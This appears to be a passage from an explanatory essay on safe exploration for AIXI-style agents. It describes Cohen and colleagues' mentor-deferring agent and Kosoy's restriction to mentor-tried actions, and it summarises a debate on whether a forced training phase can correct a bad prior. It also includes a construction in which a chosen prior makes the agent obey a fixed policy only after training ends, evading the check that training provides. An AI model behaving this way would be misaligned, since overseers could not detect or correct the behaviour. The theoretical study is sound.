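Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by letting a mentor, who could be a human, pick the action. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor. Otherwise it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs. If its horizon is bounded, its performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to 0. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

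The guarantee holds for any prior that has finite entropy and gives positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy. A dogmatic prior can't keep Mentee permanently below the mentor's level. However, if the mentor never pulls arm B either, Mentee may never discover what reward it gives.

The universal machine still influences what Mentee does between deferrals. By the mixing lemma, a designer can put most of the weight on an environment in which jumping off a cliff leads to heaven. Mentee might then jump the first time it acts on its own beliefs, even if the mentor would never do so. A design by Kosoy, which Cohen and colleagues cite, avoids this by letting the agent take an action in a given state only if the mentor has already taken it there. This design works only when there are finitely many states and the agent can observe the full state. In AIXI's general setting,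 the agent may never face the same situation twice.

### Would a training phase be enough?

When Leike and Hutter's results appeared in 2015, readers debated online whether a limited period of forced exploration would solve the problem. One participant argued that there is no single correct prior, and that developers should instead give an agent a "pure learning" phase, in which the operator overrides its controls and makes it try many actions. The agent would then learn that disobedience doesn't lead to hell. He argued that after a long enough phase, agents with different universal priors should reach the same beliefs, but conceded that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct.

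Another participant asked how the operator would know when to stop. Suppose the prior gives a large weight to a world like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No acceptable training would test that belief. In his view, an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, and forced exploration couldn't help an agent with a bad prior enough. He agreed that some priors might reliably become good after a certain amount of training, but said nobody had proposed one.

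According to the self-optimising theorem, a Bayesian agent does well if it takes over from a sufficiently good explorer. But the agent would already have to know the true environment to tell when its own estimates are close enough to the truth.

The dogmatic construction can also be delayed until training is over. The environment ν can copy the mixture ξ for the first n steps, whatever the agent does, and punish departures from π only after that. The proof works as before, except that AIXI must obey π only from step n + 1. Nothing that happens in an n-step training phase is evidence against this threat, and describing the machine takes only the extra bits needed to write down n. So for any fixed length of training, some universal machine makes AIXI as dogmatic as it would have been without training. An operator who knows the machine can choose a longer phase, but that means more forced and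 possibly dangerous actions.

A third participant hoped to find a minimum rate of exploration that would work for ordinary priors, and thought this might be easier than finding the right prior. The reply was that the right amount of exploration depends on what the agent has reason to believe. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations so far, and the only experiment that would distinguish them destroys the universe if one is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable that theory is, so the agent still needs a good prior. Forced exploration is much easier to defend in a video game, where the agent can start again each time it loses.
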